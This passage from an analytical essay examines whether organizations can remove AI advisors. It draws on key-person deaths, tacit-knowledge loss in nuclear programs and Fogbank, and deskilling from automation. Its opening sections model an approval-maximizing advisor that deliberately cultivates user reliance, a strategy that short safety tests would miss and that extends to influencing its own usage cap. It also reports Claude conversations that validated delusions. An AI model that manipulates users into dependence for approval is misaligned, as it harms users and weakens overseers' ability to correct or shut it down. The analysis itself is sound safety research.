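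The system's reward is the user's approval. Cultivating reliance lowers approval by c now, because the message is less useful. But Oberman assumes that users who rely on the advisor second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher, which adds α × ε to approval. A message that raises ε by η therefore adds α × η to the reward in every later round.

Whether this is worth it depends on the discount factor γ, which is the weight given to approval one round later. At γ = 0.95, approval in the next round counts for 95% as much as approval now, and approval in the round after that for about 90%. When reliance does not fade, the extra approval from cultivating once, starting from no reliance, is worth α × η × γ / (1 − γ) in total. That exceeds the cost c when

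γ > c / (α × η + c).

Oberman describes this threshold as the level of patience, γ, at which cultivating reliance becomes worthwhile. In his example, α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, so the threshold is 0.1 / 0.11, or about 0.909. If γ is below the threshold, the best policy is always to answer; if it is above, the best policy is to cultivate reliance until it is high enough and then stop. At γ = 0.95, cultivation takes 64 messages, after which the user follows about 47% of the advice. At γ = 0.99, it takes 229 messages and the share reaches about 90%.

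The calculation changes if each session ends after a fixed number of rounds and reliance then returns to zero. The table compares the gain from cultivating in the first round, at γ = 0.95, with its cost of 0.1.

| Rounds in a session | Value of the extra approval | Is cultivating worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.070 | No |
| 15 | 0.097 | No |
| 16 | 0.102 | Yes |
| 30 | 0.147 | Yes |
| No limit | 0.190 | Yes |

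The best policy cultivates in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round sessions, although the system and its reward are identical. A safety test that used only short conversations would not detect this. Real systems will not have such a sharp boundary, and Oberman derives the policy that would maximize approval rather than describing how existing systems behave.

### Checks, caps and resets

Oberman uses the model to compare three safeguards. A one-time check before deployment might confirm that the user doesn't yet rely on the advisor and that no single message can shift behavior very far. Both findings can be true and still offer no protection, because later messages gradually increase reliance. In the example, the user can choose between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and the advisor always recommends the easy one. The user can count on getting 1 per round on the first day,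 but only about 0.53 after the 64 messages that build reliance.

A cap keeps ε below a fixed level no matter what the advisor does. The hospital group could have managers draw up one roster in five without seeing the system's version, which would keep the share at or below 80%. This limits how much control the managers can lose in any one round, but it cannot reverse what has already happened. Suppose the system recommends every week that the group sell its only warehouse, and the managers follow the advice with a 5% chance each week, the most the cap allows. The chance that they still own the warehouse after 50 weeks is about 8%. Oberman's general limit on the loss is also weak over long periods. At γ = 0.95, it guarantees nothing unless the cap is below 5%. If the cap leaves room to build reliance, the advisor also still has an incentive to do so.

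A periodic reset returns reliance to a low level. If reliance returns to zero every 15 rounds, cultivating it no longer benefits the advisor in Oberman's example. But an advisor could still gain a lot of influence within one session if the user starts with high trust. This is a serious difficulty in practice, because the manager still remembers past sessions after the system's memory is wiped. If she has signed every roster for three years, she will probably sign the next one too.

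Even a harmless advisor reduces what the user can guarantee. Oberman considers an advisor that always recommends what the user would have done anyway. Nothing bad happens, but a user who follows 90% of its advice would still follow most of it if the advice became harmful.

The result depends heavily on the approval bonus, which Oberman assumes and does not measure. If α were 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 0.909 to 0.990, and cultivating would not be worthwhile at γ = 0.95 for any session length. Without the bonus, it would never be worthwhile. The model also leaves out the quality of the advice, so reliance grows no faster when the advisor is right. It therefore cannot explain the ward manager's habit, which came from good rosters. The model does not account for users who learn from the advice and then make a different plan.

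The model covers a single user, whose ability to work alone never declines. Oberman notes that loss of skill would cause further harm that neither caps nor resets would prevent.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Some evidence on the approval bonus comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026). In *Who's in Charge?*, they analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for conversations that risked leaving users with false beliefs (reality distortion) or value judgments that were not really their own (value judgment distortion), or leading them to act in ways that did not fit their values (action distortion).

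One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest for each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, a conversation counted as severe reality distortion if Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, and as severe action distortion if a user had handed over many decisions in different parts of life. On a test set, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

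Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The rates for the other two kinds were each between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

These ratings measure potential harm, but some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and often acted on it, and in 0.018% they had acted in ways that did not fit their values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and regretted it immediately. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

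Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had left feedback, and found that those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that reliance increases approval, but only weakly supports it, because the study compared different conversations and did not follow individual users as their reliance grew. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in this data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why, but one possible reason is a change in which users left feedback.

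The study cannot show how dependent institutions are, because it examined only single conversations from a consumer product. That data cannot be used to follow a person for months, see whether a colleague checked the advice, or find out whether anyone could have done the work without it. The study's definition of disempowerment also leaves out much of what determines whether an institution can remove an AI system. Deference does not count as disempowering in itself, and loss of skill counts only when it affects people's ability to understand the world or act on their values. A hospital whose managers signed excellent rosters for six years without reading them could score zero on every measure and still be unable to switch the system off. The low rate of disempowerment in software development is also weak evidence about dependence, since Anthropic's own engineers rely on Claude for most of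 their code.

### From one user to an organization

Applying Oberman's model to an organization would require giving each person a separate level of reliance and specifying how colleagues affect one another. Colleagues can be a strong safeguard. If three managers check each roster independently and each catches half of the mistakes, together they catch 87.5%. But each may check less carefully because the other two are also checking. If each then catches only 20%, together they catch 49%, slightly fewer than one careful manager would catch alone. They do even worse if they all read the same AI-written summary and miss the same mistakes.

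People may also learn from each other to defer. A new manager who sees everyone else sign immediately will probably do the same, whatever the system's messages are like. In the model, each person's reliance would then rise with the average reliance of their colleagues. Resetting one person's habits would achieve little, because the rest of the office would soon restore them.

An organization can make deference its official policy. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. A soldier who follows such a procedure may have no automation bias, and an experiment on individuals would not detect the problem. The researchers suggest studying it with teams in a laboratory.

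The model would also need a different reward. In a hospital, ward managers use the rostering system, but directors decide whether to renew the contract. A supplier that wants renewals might gain more by impressing the directors with monthly reports than by flattering the managers. The directors could come to rely on the system through these reports even if ward managers still overruled it every week.

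A cap is also harder to maintain in an organization. Oberman's results hold only if the advisor cannot influence the cap, but he notes that the people who enforce an institution's cap are users themselves. If the hospital group's directors ask the AI system to prepare their annual review of how much the group should rely on AI, the system can influence the cap on its own use.

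## What happens to organizations that suddenly lose a key person

The hospital group's directors have never switched off their AI system, so they can only guess how much harm removing it would do. Many organizations have lost an important person without warning, though, and economists have measured the effects. A *key person* is someone whose sudden loss would seriously damage an organization, such as a founder who knows every customer or the only programmer who understands the billing software.

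The best evidence comes from deaths and serious illnesses, which usually have nothing to do with how well an organization is doing. Researchers can therefore compare organizations that lost someone this way with similar ones that did not. Ordinary departures are misleading. For example, boards often fire a chief executive when the company is already in trouble, so if profits are still low two years later, the earlier trouble may be to blame rather than the firing.

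### Chief executives in hospital

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) links hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. It compares each firm's performance in years when its chief executive was hospitalized with years when the same executive was not. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment also fell, and financial distress became more likely.

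People miss far more work than the days they spend in hospital, which helps explain how a ten-day stay can do so much damage. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital were absent from work for an average of 39 days a year, compared with seven for those who were not hospitalized. *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (2012), an earlier version of the study with fewer firms, found no significant effect from stays of less than five days.

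A company's failure might make its chief executive ill, rather than the other way around, so the economists repeated the analysis using only illnesses that medical research does not link to stress. Executives might also wait until a quiet month to seek treatment, so the economists ran the analysis again using only the deadliest diseases, for which few people would wait. Both checks gave results similar to the original.

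When senior managers other than the chief executive went into hospital, the effect was about half as large. Firms suffered more from a chief executive's absence if they were growing fast, employed highly educated people, or concentrated power at the top, as family firms and firms without a board tend to do.

In the 2010 working paper *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen and colleagues found that profitability fell by about one percentage point in the years around a chief executive's death, but did not fall after other board members died. INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches, reports a fall of a full percentage point when a chief executive is in hospital for ten days or more. A death may be no more harmful than a long illness because a company appoints a successor when its chief executive dies, but waits when it expects the chief executive to recover.

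### Founders who died

John Ilhan, who founded the Australian mobile phone chain Crazy John's, died suddenly in October 2007. His widow sold her 75% stake to Vodafone the following year, and less than five years later Vodafone announced it would close the stores. Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* describes the case and reports research on whether such declines are typical.

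Becker and Hvide (2022), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 Norwegian founders, defined as anyone who owned at least 10% of a firm when it started. A founder's death reduced sales at larger startups by about 60% on average, while the main effect among small ones was that more of them closed.

An earlier version, *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2015), covered 205 majority owners who died. Becker and Hvide matched each of their firms with a similar one that started in the same year and whose owner did not die. An owner's death reduced the firm's survival rate by about 25% and doubled its probability of bankruptcy. After four or five years the firms showed no sign of catching up, although the economists had expected them to recover after an initial dip.

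To test whether losing any leader would hurt a young firm as much as losing its founder, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of founders who were running their firms with those of chief executives who had not founded theirs. The founders' deaths did much more damage, so most of the loss seems to come from what the founder contributed, not from the disruption of changing leaders. A year's notice would give a firm time to organize a handover, but that would not help much if nobody else could do what the founder did.

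Larger and older firms seem to cope better, although the evidence is mixed. The earlier version found no effect among the largest fifth of firms, those with more than about eight employees, but these firms varied so much that an effect would have been hard to detect. The effect was also weaker in firms more than seven years old. However, Monash Business School reports that in the larger sample, startups more than eight years old also suffered a large and lasting fall in sales. In the United States, *Founding Teams and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2021) found that the death of a founding team member made startups smaller, less productive and less likely to survive, especially if the team was small.

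### What it costs to replace an ordinary employee

Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used German social security records to study about 34,000 small firms, with about 14 employees on average, in which a full-time employee under 65 died unexpectedly. They excluded anyone who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years. They matched each firm with another of the same size and similar pay that had a surviving employee of the same age, sex and education level, with similar earnings.

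After an employee died, the firms made only 0.40 extra hires on average in the first year, 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third. They also paid the remaining workers about 0.6% more in the first year, apparently to keep them from leaving. Over five years the extra pay came to about €4,200 per firm, or 13% of what the dead employee had earned in a year. If workers were easy to replace, the firms would have quickly hired someone similar, and the death would not have affected anyone else's pay.

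The extra pay is only part of the cost of losing someone. The economists used a model of hiring and wages to estimate, from how firms responded, that replacing one worker costs 65% to 278% of an annual salary. The low estimate applies if some of the extra pay was for longer hours.

A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion. Over five years, the firms paid each remaining worker €534 more in total, and each stayed an average of 0.022 years longer, or about eight days. That works out to about €24,300 for each extra year of an experienced worker's time, on top of the normal salary. The firms would hardly have paid that much if new workers had been cheap to find and train.

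Surveys of employers usually put the cost of hiring and training at about one month's pay. Model-based estimates are much higher, perhaps because surveys miss the slower work while a new employee learns how the firm operates. But these estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions. A different assumption about competition between firms raised the estimated cost to 440% of a salary, though it also implied that the market wage was below zero.

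Replacement costs were about twice as high in thin labor markets, where relatively few local people do the same kind of work. This result is uncertain because the pay differences behind it were not statistically significant. In an earlier version of the paper, Jäger and Heining (2022) concluded that specialized skills also made workers more expensive to replace, but the evidence in the 2024 revision is mixed.

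### Lost collaborators and abandoned software

The damage from losing a key person can spread so widely that nobody notices how large it is. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly and their coauthors at American medical schools. They compared these coauthors with similar researchers whose eminent coauthors had not died. After a death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

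The scientists had an average of 47 such coauthors each. If each coauthor's output fell by 5 to 8%, the combined loss equaled the normal output of two to four coauthors. A university that considered only who would take over the dead scientist's laboratory would miss this loss.

The fall was steeper for coauthors who worked on similar topics. It was no steeper if the dead scientist had been well connected to the main government funding agency, which suggests that the coauthors lost a source of ideas rather than access to funding.

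Some open-source software projects, whose code anyone may use and change, depend on one or two people for nearly everything. A project's *truck factor* is the smallest number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck before work on it stopped.

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino et al., 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 315 had lost all the developers they depended on, and 128 of those (41%) survived because new developers took over. Most of the new developers took over because they used the software themselves. Their main difficulties were finding the time and getting permission to change the official copy of the code.

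These figures do not show that losing developers caused the other 59% of projects to fail. The study had no matched comparison group, and developers may leave a project because people no longer need it. Some developers also come back. *Myth: The loss of core developers is a critical issue for OSS communities* (2024) cites a study of 18 projects in which developers who had abandoned a project had a 35 to 55% chance of returning.

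### Deaths that made things better

The death of a leading scientist can hurt their collaborators but help other researchers in the field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin compared the specialties of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar specialties that had not lost a leading figure. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in the field, but other researchers published much more. These newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different earlier work, and wrote a disproportionate share of the papers that later became highly cited.

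Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the leading scientists, who do not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. After a leading scientist died, however, fewer outsiders entered the field if the scientist's close collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or publication.

An organization that estimates what it would lose by removing an advisor may therefore overlook replacements that appear only after the position is vacant. A capable planner has little reason to apply to the hospital group while software does the planning, and a small supplier may not try to compete with a system that every manager already uses.

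Investors sometimes treat an executive's death as good news. Salas (2010), in *Entrenchment, governance, and the stock price reaction to sudden executive deaths*, found that share prices rose by 6.8% on average when the executive had been in office for more than ten years and the shares had performed poorly over the previous three years. One would expect this if some of these executives were entrenched, like the managers in Shleifer and Vishny's model. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, found that the deaths of many chief executives caused large changes in share prices, and that investors valued some of the executives highly but considered others overpaid or a poor match for the job.

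Founders of established companies may be particularly likely to stay too long. Becker and Hvide (2015) describe a study of 53 listed American companies in which share prices fell on average when a chief executive died, but rose if the chief executive was also the founder. Founders may hold back mature companies, even though startups depend on them.

### Costly losses and failures to remove

How much an organization would lose if someone left does not show whether it is keeping someone it should remove. A founder whose death would reduce sales by 60% may be excellent at the job, in which case nobody should want to remove her. A mediocre finance director may keep his post for fifteen years because he is friends with the chairman, even though his death would do the company almost no harm.

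The studies of hospital stays, founders, employees and coauthors measure only the damage from losing someone. They help to estimate C in the removal threshold, but they cannot show whether the expected harm from keeping the person was greater. The share-price studies come closer, because investors weigh the harm that has ended against the disruption. If the price rises after a death that nobody had prepared for, investors think the company is better off despite the disruption. The board could presumably have gained more by removing the executive earlier, with a successor ready.

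Even so, a rise in the share price after an executive's death does not prove that firing the executive would have been worthwhile, because firing would have meant a severance payment and perhaps a lawsuit or a fight among the directors.

A company's share price can also hold steady after the loss of an executive who was hard to replace. Suppose a company is worth 100 under its chief executive and 90 under anyone else, but she is paid 10 more than a successor would be. The owners are left with 90 either way, so her death need not affect the share price, even though the company depended on her for a tenth of its value. *What death can tell*, a study of executives who died suddenly, found that those whom investors valued most were also paid more, which is some evidence that pay works this way.

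The clearest evidence on planned removals comes from startups whose investors replaced the founder. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2018) found that replacing the founder improved performance. Startups that replace their founders tend to do worse than others, but that may be because investors are more likely to replace the founder of a struggling company. To account for this, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 American states' laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict people from leaving to work for a competitor. The changes affected how many outside executives were available, for reasons unrelated to any particular startup.

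A founder's sudden death therefore tends to damage a startup, while a deliberate replacement can help it. Preparation probably explains part of the difference, since investors can line up a successor before they act. But investors also choose which founders to replace, presumably those doing a poor job, so the two sets of results cannot show how much a handover reduces the damage when an organization removes someone it still needs.

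### How large the cost of removal might be

The German estimates put the cost of replacing an ordinary employee at between about eight months' and almost three years' salary. If the hospital group needed twelve new planners, replacing them would cost about 8 to 33 annual salaries, which an organization with 4,000 staff could probably afford. A startup that depends on its founder could lose most of its sales or fail entirely if the founder were suddenly gone. The figures for sudden losses are probably too high for cases where the organization has prepared for the same person's removal.

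These estimates may still be too low for an AI system that does the work of a whole department. The loss of one planner would hardly affect a hospital group of 4,000, but none of these studies measured what happens when an organization loses all its planners at once. In the German model, doubling the rate of hiring raises the cost of the next recruit by only about 4%. But that estimate comes from firms that had lost one worker out of about fourteen and still had others who could train a newcomer, whereas the hospital group has no planners left to train anyone.

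The hospital group may also have trouble finding recruits. If other hospitals in the region adopted similar systems and stopped employing planners, the group would be hiring in a thin labor market, where the German estimates of replacement costs are about twice as high. New planners would also need to learn the group's wards, suppliers and staffing rules, much of which the old planners may never have written down.

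Unlike a firm whose founder has died, the group can normally get its missing advisor back, because the supplier can switch the AI system on again. The directors could therefore turn it off briefly to find out how well the staff manage without it. But a test of only a day or two could be falsely reassuring. The Danish firms showed no measurable harm when their chief executives spent less than five days in hospital, but lost a significant share of their profits when the stays were longer.

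## How organizations lose knowledge they no longer use

The hospital group's planners left written procedures when they retired. One procedure was to "balance experience across night shifts". A planner with fifteen years in the job knew that this meant putting an extra senior nurse on the stroke ward after a public holiday, along with many other things she probably couldn't have listed. A newcomer with only the written procedure would have to learn these things from her mistakes.

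*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people gain through practice and that documents do not fully capture. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that people know more than they can put into words. Most cyclists, for example, cannot explain how they stay upright. The sociologist Harry Collins found that physics laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser succeeded only after contact with people who had already built one.

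Tacit knowledge lasts only while people practice it and teach it to others, whereas written knowledge can survive disuse as long as somebody keeps a copy and can read it. Someone may rediscover a lost skill by working it out from scratch, as some archaeologists believe they have done with Stone Age flint-working, but they cannot be sure it is the same skill.

### Whether nuclear weapons could be forgotten

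In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if all design and production of nuclear weapons stopped for perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge could disappear, and anyone who wanted the weapons again would to some extent have to reinvent them. They disagreed in part with most experts, who assume that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons because the physics is widely published. The fullest version of their case is a chapter that MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

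In 1942 the physicists planning the first atomic bomb thought it would be easy to build once they had the nuclear material. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that three experienced men and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Early plans for the laboratory allowed for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some were purifying plutonium, which the plans had not included, but many were working on practical problems the physicists had underestimated, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

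The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25% of it. They relied on judgment to decide when to trust the programs. A new designer with a suitable physics background took about five years to become useful, and one interviewee counted only about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s. Another interviewee had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but gave up.

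The last evidence comes from countries that followed the United States. If documents were enough, a country that had them should have finished much faster than the Americans.

| Country | Program began | First test | What it had from earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed diagram and description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | A manual written from memory, and staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
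| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known design to copy |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and some leftover Soviet data |

The Soviet and British teams both tried to copy the American design, and both took longer than the Americans had. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they could list the bomb's components. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not damage. In 1944 British planners expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the program had more than 5,000.

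These dates are weak evidence about design alone, because each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, which was usually a much larger job. Britain also had fewer resources than the United States, and other parts of its government were reluctant to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the first test in each of these countries seems to have worked, which would be surprising if success depended entirely on local know-how.

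Iraq's nuclear weapons program is a better test of whether money can replace experience. From the mid-1970s Iraq bought computers, furnaces and precision instruments, and its staff searched the published literature thoroughly. It still had no bomb in 1991, and a shortage of skilled people was one of the main reasons. However, Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and foreign governments had intercepted some of Iraq's purchases.

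The designers had a motive to stress how much their judgment mattered, since many opposed a ban on nuclear testing and their jobs were at risk. But the minority who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which would slow a new nuclear weapons program but not stop it. A country that started again would know that the task was possible, which the Americans did not know in 1942. It could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives work. It might also settle for a crude weapon that needed much less expertise, though nobody has shown that this would work.

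During an earlier pause in testing, weapons designers grew more certain of their computer programs while losing some of their ability to judge them. This effect matters more for organizations with an AI advisor. The United States voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958, and designers relied more on their programs. Some senior staff left toward the end. One interviewee recalled that people began to believe their calculations, and that the young "really believe them if the old timers have left". They lost this confidence when a test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how aging affected some weapons.

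The hospital group could lose knowledge in the same way. Once the last planner who ever doubted a roster has retired, the remaining staff may trust the system more simply because none of them can see what is wrong with it.

### Remaking Fogbank

The United States had trouble remaking Fogbank, the code name for a classified material it had produced only about two decades before. The material is used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the weapons, began a program to extend the life of these warheads and needed a new supply of Fogbank.

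The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, later investigated what went wrong. According to its report *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. Workers had dismantled the production plant, except for a small pilot facility.

The first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007 and was finished in September 2008. The trouble cost $69 million:

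- $22 million to fix Fogbank production
- $23 million to develop a substitute material
- $24 million to keep the plant that assembles the warheads on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills

The delay also forced the Navy to replace aging parts in old warheads that it had expected to swap for refurbished ones.

Lost knowledge was only part of the cause. The agency had recognized the danger in 2000 and had a sensible plan to open a new plant two years early so that staff could relearn the process, have them practice in the pilot facility in the meantime, and work on a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, after disputes over safety rules. The agency cut off money for the pilot facility when other programs took priority. It also dropped the substitute, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again after making it before. In its own review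 of an earlier warhead program, the agency had warned against that assumption. GAO concluded that the agency might have avoided the delay and the extra cost if it had carried out its plan.

Los Alamos described the technical side in its own journal in 2009, and The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarizes the account. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records and built a plant that met modern safety standards. The new material was purer than the old, but the warhead needed an impurity that the old process had left in. Staff had to change the new process to put the impurity back, and the agency recertified production in 2008.

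The new team had evidently not learned from the records that the impurity mattered, and the original workers may never have known it either. A process can work for years for a reason nobody has noticed, and even interviewing all the retiring staff would not reveal it. For example, the hospital group's old planners might have built their rosters around a bus timetable without realizing that this was why so few nurses arrived late.

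Supporters of a new warhead design cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason to stop refurbishing old warheads. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, written by a group that favors disarmament, replies that the agency only had to make Fogbank production a priority. The group is right that the knowledge was recoverable, but making production a priority did not bring quick results. In March 2007 the agency launched "Code Blue", an emergency effort that brought in the design laboratories and production plants, and it still missed the September deadline.

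### How fast organizations forget

Economists have tried to measure how fast organizations forget in industries where output is easy to count. Workers usually need fewer hours per ship or aircraft as they build more of them. If a shipyard needs more hours than its past output would predict, some of its experience has presumably stopped being useful. Linda Argote and colleagues found that knowledge faded in wartime American shipyards, though Peter Thompson later estimated a lower rate. Lanier Benkard found forgetting in aircraft production too.

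The gap between a high estimate and a low one matters a great deal because the loss compounds. If an organization loses a share d of its remaining knowledge each month, the share left after n months is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

If an organization loses 5% of its remaining knowledge of unused work each month, it keeps 95% after one month, about 90% after two, and 54% (0.95¹²) after twelve. The rates in the table are illustrative and apply only if nobody practices the work in the meantime.

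| Monthly loss | Left after one year | Left after six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 48% |
| 3% | 69% | 11% |
| 5% | 54% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 28% | less than 0.1% |

A group that loses 1% of its remaining knowledge each month and one that loses 3% might both cope after one year. After six years, the first still has almost half its knowledge and the second has about a ninth.

"Knowledge" here means useful experience, so an organization with 54% left works about as efficiently as it did when it had 54% as much experience. The figure is not the share of rosters it gets right. If each doubling of experience cuts the hours a job takes by 20%, a group that loses 5% of its knowledge a month would need about 22% more hours for the same job after a year. After six years it would need more than three times as many hours, so work that twelve planners used to do would at first need about 39.

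The formula probably oversimplifies by assuming that knowledge is lost at a constant rate, since people may forget details within weeks but remember the main principles for decades. Rates from shipyards and aircraft factories may also be a poor guide to hospital planning.

Guy David and Tanguy Brachet studied ambulance crews and separated two causes of forgetting that the other figures combine. Experienced staff may leave (turnover), or they may stay and get worse at something they rarely do (skill decay). Each needs a different remedy. Suppose one of the hospital group's former planners now works in its finance department. Drawing up a roster by hand every month would keep her skills fresh, but it would not replace her colleagues who retired. The group could have kept their knowledge only by having them train successors. AI use may also speed up skill decay among the people who stay.

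### What documents keep and what takes years to rebuild

Documents preserve some knowledge well. The British team had to repeat American experiments because the numerical results had stayed at Los Alamos, and a copy would have saved them the work. Drawings, measurements, lists of materials and computer programs also keep well, as long as someone remembers that they exist. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989 and documented the work throughout. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plant's records went into a vault when it closed, and people nearly forgot about them.

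Organizations have trouble preserving judgments that depend on the senses or long experience. One step in making a warhead was to remove all the oxide from a metal surface. Workers could tell it was clean when it turned shiny and then slightly hazy, and MacKenzie and Spinardi report that no instrument the engineers tried could match the human eye. Even a complete specification left some things to the production workers' common knowledge.

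The hospital group's files would probably preserve its contracts, ward sizes and legal limits on working hours. Old rosters would show what the planners decided, but rarely which options they rejected, or why.

A skill also depends on the equipment and institutions around it. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) examines how to make disarmament hard to reverse, and treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a network of materials, skills and institutions. An organization that has adopted an AI advisor may dismantle a similar network without meaning to. Even if the hospital group's planners all came back, they might find that suppliers no longer take phone orders and that nobody collects the ward reports they used to read.

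Most of this lost knowledge can be rebuilt. The Soviet Union and Britain made their bombs, and the United States made Fogbank again. But these were national programs with large budgets, and they took years. They also drew on people with related experience, such as the mechanical engineer the Soviet program brought in when its scientists struggled with production. A hospital group could surely relearn rostering much faster than a country can learn to build a bomb, but it would still need someone to learn from.

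Waiting for new planners adds to the harm. Suppose the directors decide to remove the AI system but cannot switch it off until new planners are ready in eight months. If its bad purchasing advice costs 2 a month, in the same units as before, the wait costs another 16, which may be bearable. But if the directors learn that an intruder has been altering the system's recommendations on which patients get beds, they cannot wait eight months and will have only the procedures in the filing cabinet to rely on.

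## What AI assistance does to the skills needed to replace it

If an intruder alters the AI system's recommendations and the hospital group has to switch the system off overnight, the staff who take over will face unreliable data and canceled operations, and most of them will not have drawn up a roster in years. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in automated factories and aircraft cockpits.

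Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including the duty to take over when the machinery fails. Something has usually gone wrong when operators take over, so they need more skill than usual just when they are out of practice. Experienced operators change a plant's output level with a few smooth adjustments, but those who are out of practice overshoot in both directions and can't easily tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or they misjudged their last adjustment. Operators who take over also know too little about what has been happening in the plant. In manually controlled plants, operators often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

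Asking people just to watch the machine works no better. Nobody can watch a screen attentively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it, and Bainbridge noted that people who keep a log can write down the numbers without taking them in. Staff also have little basis for judging the computer's decisions if the company installed it because it decides better than people do. She knew of one plant where operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were there to stop them, which at least kept the operators in practice. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in.

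*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a tool does the work. An experienced planner may get worse at planning from lack of practice. A newcomer may never learn to plan at all, which *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) calls "never-skilling". A manager may also lose the ability to recognize a bad roster, whether or not she could ever write one.

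### Experienced doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 began using AI to spot growths, on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

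The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of the AI made doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off.

However, the clinics' caseload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that this could make a significant difference.

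Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had managed without it a few months earlier. If they had lost only their unaided skill, the AI should have made up for at least some of the loss, so a change in patients or workload probably explains part of the fall. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. Much of the decline in the unaided rate came from five doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the other 14 fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance.

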